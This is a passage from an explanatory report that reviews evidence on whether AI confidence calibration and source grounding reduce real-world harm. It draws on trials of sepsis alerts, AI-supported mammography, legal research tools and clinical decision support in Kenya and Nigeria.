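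These are correlations, since nobody varied the quotations at random, and quoting a trivia question is different from citing a leaflet. Still, they suggest that people can trust an answer more because it looks well supported. The charity should probably show the most important facts about a source without requiring a click. A link titled "Housing benefit: northern country, 2026 rules" would warn more southern users than one titled "Source 1".

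### What the person has to know

Even a user who correctly reads how confident a model is may be unable to use that information. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people got better at judging which of the model's answers were right when the wording matched its confidence, but their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

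Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found a similar result with numerical scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. People followed the AI more often when its confidence was high, but their decisions were no better. Poelitz and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to people struggling with the same cases as the AI.

Suppose the benefits chatbot tells someone that they can claim, with an accurate confidence of 60%. A user who knows nothing else about the rules would be right 60% of the time if they accepted the answer and 40% of the time if they rejected it. Accepting is the better choice at any confidence above 50%, so the exact figure above that doesn't affect which answer they should believe. Rejecting the answer makes sense only if the user knows something that the chatbot has missed. Otherwise, the figure is useful only if the user can look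 the answer up, ask an adviser or put off the decision.

The trivia players knew things that their AI teammates did not. Their initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and those of a randomly picked AI teammate 59.4%, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. That is slightly better than the 77.6% they would have scored by always choosing the better of the two AI answers. The researchers had commissioned questions that suited the different strengths of people and AI, so teams may gain less in other settings.

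Confidence scores contributed little to this success. Teams relied on them in only 2.2% of the decisions to revise an answer, and were right in 52.3% of those cases. The scores came from different systems and were not comparable. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

Software can sometimes use a confidence score better than the person reading it. Cohen and colleagues took visual-puzzle answers from people who had seen the AI's probabilities and calculated how a simple rule would have changed their accuracy. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. This was calculated afterwards from the same group's answers, so the rule still needs a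 test on new people.

The woman in the south cannot judge whether 10,000 is the right savings limit, and lowering the chatbot's confidence from 90% to 60% would not show her what is wrong. But she knows where she lives, so if the answer began "In the northern country, you can claim if your savings are below 10,000", she could see at once that it did not apply to her.

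## Whether calibration and grounding reduce harm in real use

To show that calibration reduces harm, researchers would have to deploy two versions of a system that differ only in calibration and count the people harmed under each. The hospital with the dose assistant, for example, could randomly assign wards to get either the raw or the corrected confidence. Every ward would use the same model, drug list and 80% threshold, and researchers would count the patients who receive a dangerous dose. A test of grounding would work the same way, with the approved drug list or the grounding filter switched on in half of the wards.

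None of the studies below isolates the effect of calibration or grounding. Some measure deaths, missed cancers or failed treatment, but compare a whole AI system with no AI. Others come closer to changing only one part of the system, but measure outcomes short of harm, such as false alarms or invented citations.

Claims that calibration protects patients often rest on reasoning rather than direct evidence. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* argues that misplaced confidence can lead to harmful decisions, so health systems should demand evidence of calibration. The net benefit calculations for statins support the claim that misplaced confidence can lead to harm, but they cannot show how often miscalibration hurts anyone in practice.

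### A sepsis alarm that can withhold judgment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and earlier treatment works better. COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of developing it. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. COMPOSER uses a form of conformal prediction to compare a patient's data with stored examples of earlier patients, some with sepsis and some without. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, perhaps because many test results are missing, the model labels the case indeterminate and gives no risk score.

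In data from two American health systems, COMPOSER labelled as indeterminate roughly 20% of the time windows for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. It raised 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than the baseline models. In the second hospital's intensive care unit, its rate was equivalent to about 21 false alarms a day for every 20 beds, compared with 142 for a simple neural network. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the indeterminate label, but the simple network also lacked COMPOSER's method for handling missing data, so the label may explain only part of the difference.

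*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) later provided evidence on deaths. The study covered 6,217 sepsis patients in two emergency departments, 1,152 of whom arrived in the five months after the model, COMPOSER, went live. When COMPOSER predicted a high risk of sepsis, a nurse got an alert and decided whether to tell a doctor.

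| | Sepsis patients who died in hospital |
|---|---|
| Before COMPOSER | 10.3% |
| After COMPOSER | 9.5% |
| Expected after that date without COMPOSER, from a statistical model | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) |

The reported benefit is the difference between the last two rows, 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives in five months. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, which could easily be chance among this many patients. The rest of the benefit comes from the statistical model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen.

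The estimate may be right, since it adjusts for the season and for how ill the patients were, and the five months included the winter. But both departments used COMPOSER, so the study had no department without it for comparison. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

Boussina and colleagues do offer a plausible explanation for a benefit. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse answered the alert by promising to notify a doctor immediately. The second finding is weaker than it looks because nurses probably make that promise most often for patients who are obviously ill and would have been treated quickly anyway.

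Even if COMPOSER saved all 22 patients, the study would show only that the whole alert system worked. Labeling some cases indeterminate could have helped by keeping false alarms rare, so that nurses still took the alerts seriously. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month and dismissed only about 6% without giving a reason. To test this, the hospitals would have to run COMPOSER with the indeterminate label in some departments and without it in others.

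They would also have to follow the indeterminate patients. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat these patients differently from low-risk ones. A nurse who sees no alert may assume that the patient is safe, even though COMPOSER has not classified the patient's risk. The mortality study also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

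The San Diego group has since made a more controlled comparison, though of alarms instead of deaths. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model that reads the clinical notes, but only when COMPOSER's risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the range in which it is least certain. The language model looks for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. In that range, the system raises an alarm only if sepsis is among the five likeliest diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. These are the results for 754 emergency visits in 2024:

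| | COMPOSER alone | With the clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alarms that were right | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per day for 20 beds | About 16 | About 4 |

This comparison is the clearest sign in the sepsis work that context helps, because both columns cover the same patients and the same underlying model. The alarm thresholds differed, but raising a threshold usually means catching fewer cases, and here the share caught did not change. Some of the remaining false alarms may have been useful, since two clinicians reviewed 50 and agreed that there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection in 31. Nobody measured whether fewer patients died.

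### A risk score for mammograms

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each scan from 1 to 10, and the second radiologist read only the scans that scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading.

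The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. This outcome is a much more direct measure of harm than a test-set score, although it does not measure deaths.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

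The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported reading did not greatly increase interval cancers, but it does not establish a reduction. The AI group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A screening program short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system on these results.

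The risk score's contribution is less clear. Radiologists in the AI group also had the software's help in detecting suspicious findings, which may explain why they caught more cancers. Separating the two effects would have required another group of women whose radiologists used the score but not the detection help.

The trial also provides little evidence about calibration, because it tested the software's discrimination together with a rule that used the score to set the number of readers. That number depended only on whether a scan scored 10. If the software had attached a cancer risk of 5% or 50% to that top category, the same scans would have gone to the same number of radiologists.

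The rule also depends on the software version, and MASAI used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with the newer 2.1 and found that the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The update looks like an improvement, as long as it did not also give the top score to many more healthy women. Either way, a clinic that upgraded would send a different set of scans to the second radiologist, under a rule that nobody had tested in a trial with the new scores.

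Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, randomizes what happens after a high AI score. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, women could take part if their mammogram looked clear but their AI score was in the top 6.9%. The trial randomly chose which of them got an additional MRI scan, and its main outcome is advanced cancer over 27 months. It can show whether the extra scan helps women with high scores, but not how much the scan would have helped women with low scores, because none of them took part. The value of the score itself must therefore still be partly inferred.

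### Legal research tools

Source grounding can be tested more directly in law, because an invented court decision is easy to detect by looking it up. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 127 law students that compared Vincent AI, a RAG tool that draws on legal sources, with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without such retrieval. Each student did six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analyzing a complaint. They used each tool for two tasks and no AI for the other two (Law Quadrangle, 2025).

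LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports 3 hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students using no AI. This fits the idea that retrieval prevents hallucinations, but the numbers are small. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucination, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time.

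The tools also differed in ways other than retrieval. Vincent AI supplies ready-made prompts for common legal tasks, and o1-preview plans its response before writing it. A cleaner test would give all the students the same model and connect it to the legal database for only half of them.

o1-preview did better than the grounded tool, Vincent AI, in some respects. Both improved quality on four of the six tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and by 10% to 28% with o1-preview, which also deepened the legal analysis. A supervising lawyer might prefer o1-preview's stronger arguments and check its citations, but a client without a lawyer would probably be safer with Vincent AI, which invents less. The trial measured errors that could lead to harm, but not harm itself, because no real client depended on the work.

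Commercial products that use retrieval still hallucinate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated, though less than GPT-4, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* reports. An earlier version of the paper, *Legal RAG Hallucinations* (2024), counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted incomplete answers separately.

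Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent court decisions, but the model can still make wrong claims about real ones. These errors may be more dangerous because someone has to read the decision to catch them.

In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and Magesh and Surani mention many similar incidents since. These cases show that the harm is real, but counting them cannot show whether grounding prevents it. That would require knowing which tool produced each citation and how many lawyers used each tool without trouble. The count could also rise simply because judges have started to check citations.

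*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial of a tool that searches patient records and links each claim in its answer to the original entry. Twenty clinicians worked through 200 cases, some with Scout and some with the record system alone. They finished 37.6% faster with Scout, and their work was no less accurate or complete, within the margin the researchers allowed. The trial did not include a version of Scout without links, so it is unclear from the results whether the links prevented mistakes.

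Supplying documents can also cause errors, as the written procedure did in the wound-care study. A trial of grounding would therefore have to count the errors that documents cause as well as those they prevent.

### A clinical assistant fitted to Kenya

The largest body of evidence on situational grounding comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it a summary of Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practices. The assistant reads what the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the visit until the officer acknowledges it.

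Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that, in early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' way of working too drastically, and the officers would have learned to ignore alerts if there were too many. Penda therefore made the rule more lenient but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure.

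The study covered 39,849 visits to officers with or without AI Consult. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of visits and marked the errors:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These effects are large because errors were common without AI Consult. The figures imply that about a third of those visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. Yet when Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result, although the physicians who identified the errors were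 independent.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

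Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a small harm.

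The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients attended different clinics. Suppose treatment fails more often at clinic X than at clinic Y, and that AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter at both:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic X | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Failures at clinic Y | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
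| Failures overall | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) |

In this example, AI helps at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because more of its patients attend the clinic where treatment often fails. The real trial had similar imbalances. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI Consult and only 90 saw one with it, while at Kawangware 24 saw an officer without it and 329 saw one with it. The researchers could not keep the numbers even at every clinic because they randomized officers rather than patients. These imbalances are the most likely reason the two figures conflict, and they make the adjusted figure a better guide to the effect of AI Consult, although the benefit remains uncertain.

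The trial also looked at whether officers took the advice. Six Kenyan family physicians served as an expert panel, which reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |

The panel approved of 91.8% of the advice, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of it, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought officers were justified in their choice to follow or depart from the advice in only 28.4% of cases. A more accurate assistant would not have improved those choices much. But one red alert in 24 was at least somewhat unsafe, so officers who followed every alert would sometimes have made things worse.

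Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that AI Consult caused serious harm. The AI group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the other group had 17, far too few to rule out a rare danger. Notes were better with AI Consult, and reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in designing or analyzing the trial.

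Neither Kenyan study tested AI Consult without its local guidelines. A version with a generic prompt might have done just as well, or it might have recommended drugs and tests that the clinics did not have.

### Doctors who saw the same patients

In both Kenyan studies, the physicians who judged the quality of care worked from written notes. A study in Nigeria suggests that judging care from notes can make AI look more helpful than it is. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient without using either plan, and afterwards rated both versions without knowing which was the revised one.

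After seeing the AI's comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%. They reported after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans left out needed medicines slightly less often but included tests of no clinical use more often.

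The researchers also asked senior academic doctors to judge 59 of the cases from the notes alone. They chose cases where the treating physician's ratings were unusually bad or had changed sharply, so the error rates are not typical, but the senior doctors and treating physicians rated the same patients.

| Who judged the plans | Change in plans with an error after the AI's comments |
|---|---|
| Academic doctors, from the notes | 15.8 points fewer |
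| Physicians who had examined the patients | 3.6 points fewer (could be chance) |

Either group could be right. The academic doctors had more training and gave the AI credit mainly for its advice on uncontrolled high blood pressure. The treating physicians had met the patients and may have known that the advice would not work for them. Still, their disagreement is a reason for caution about the Kenyan error figures, because people who read only the notes will tend to rate a tool highly if it improves the notes.

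Laboratory tests provided a third assessment. After the AI's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anemia, of which only one (3.7%) was positive, compared with about 11% when the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms more widely. The AI was therefore directing the extra tests to the wrong patients. It also led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, so dropping them was an improvement, but one would have been positive. In that case, the AI had advised making sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

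Missing context explains some of the poor advice. The AI made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the suggestions about tests improved, but the AI still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. This is some of the most direct evidence that better information about the patient improves a model's advice, though the improvement was modest.

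The health workers did not filter the advice well either. They followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer to the physician's, barely more than the 53% expected from choosing at random. Laboratory studies of reliance found the same weakness, and this study found it in trained staff seeing real patients. The advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study measured the quality of plans, not harm.

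### Why fewer errors may not mean less harm

In the Kenyan studies, reviewers saw clear improvements in the officers' decisions, but patients' health did not clearly improve. The decisions may have improved less than the notes did, or the benefit to patients may have been too small for the trial to detect.

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large cut in errors prevents few bad outcomes. Suppose treatment fails for 20 patients in 1,000, and clinician error causes 10 of those failures. If the AI flags six of those 10 errors, clinicians act on half of the flags, and acting prevents the failure two times out of three, then the AI prevents two failures and the failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.8%.

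Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. A trial with the same allowance for patients who share a clinician, and the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect, would need more than 30,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% and about 220,000 to detect a fall from 2% to 1.8%. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in these would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

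An assistant cannot help patients when clinicians ignore its advice, and its effect becomes harder to measure. If it prevents two failures when clinicians act on half of its flags, it would prevent four if they acted on all of them, and a trial would need only about a quarter as many patients to detect the effect. Korom and colleagues found that the reduction in errors grew once Penda actively encouraged officers to use AI Consult. Getting clinicians to act on good advice may therefore help patients more than further improving accuracy or calibration.

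Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. If an assistant gets more people treated for high blood pressure, as the academic doctors in Nigeria thought it might, fewer people would have strokes years later. Some harms are also slow to appear, such as resistance to antibiotics or the loss of skills that clinicians no longer practice. MASAI's results are more informative than those of most AI trials partly because the trial allowed two years for interval cancers to appear.

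These difficulties would all be worse in a trial of calibration or grounding alone, because two versions of the same assistant will usually differ less than an assistant and no assistant. The most practical approach is to measure a common outcome that follows directly from the decision. The benefits charity could randomly choose which users get answers that begin by naming the country they apply to, and later ask all users whether the benefits office accepted their claim. If 5% of users now make a claim they are not entitled to, and the change halved that figure, about 1,800 users would be enough to detect the difference. Instead of counting deaths, the hospital could count dangerous doses that reach a patient, provided that the pharmacists who judge the doses know the patient's weight and kidney function as well as what the assistant wrote.
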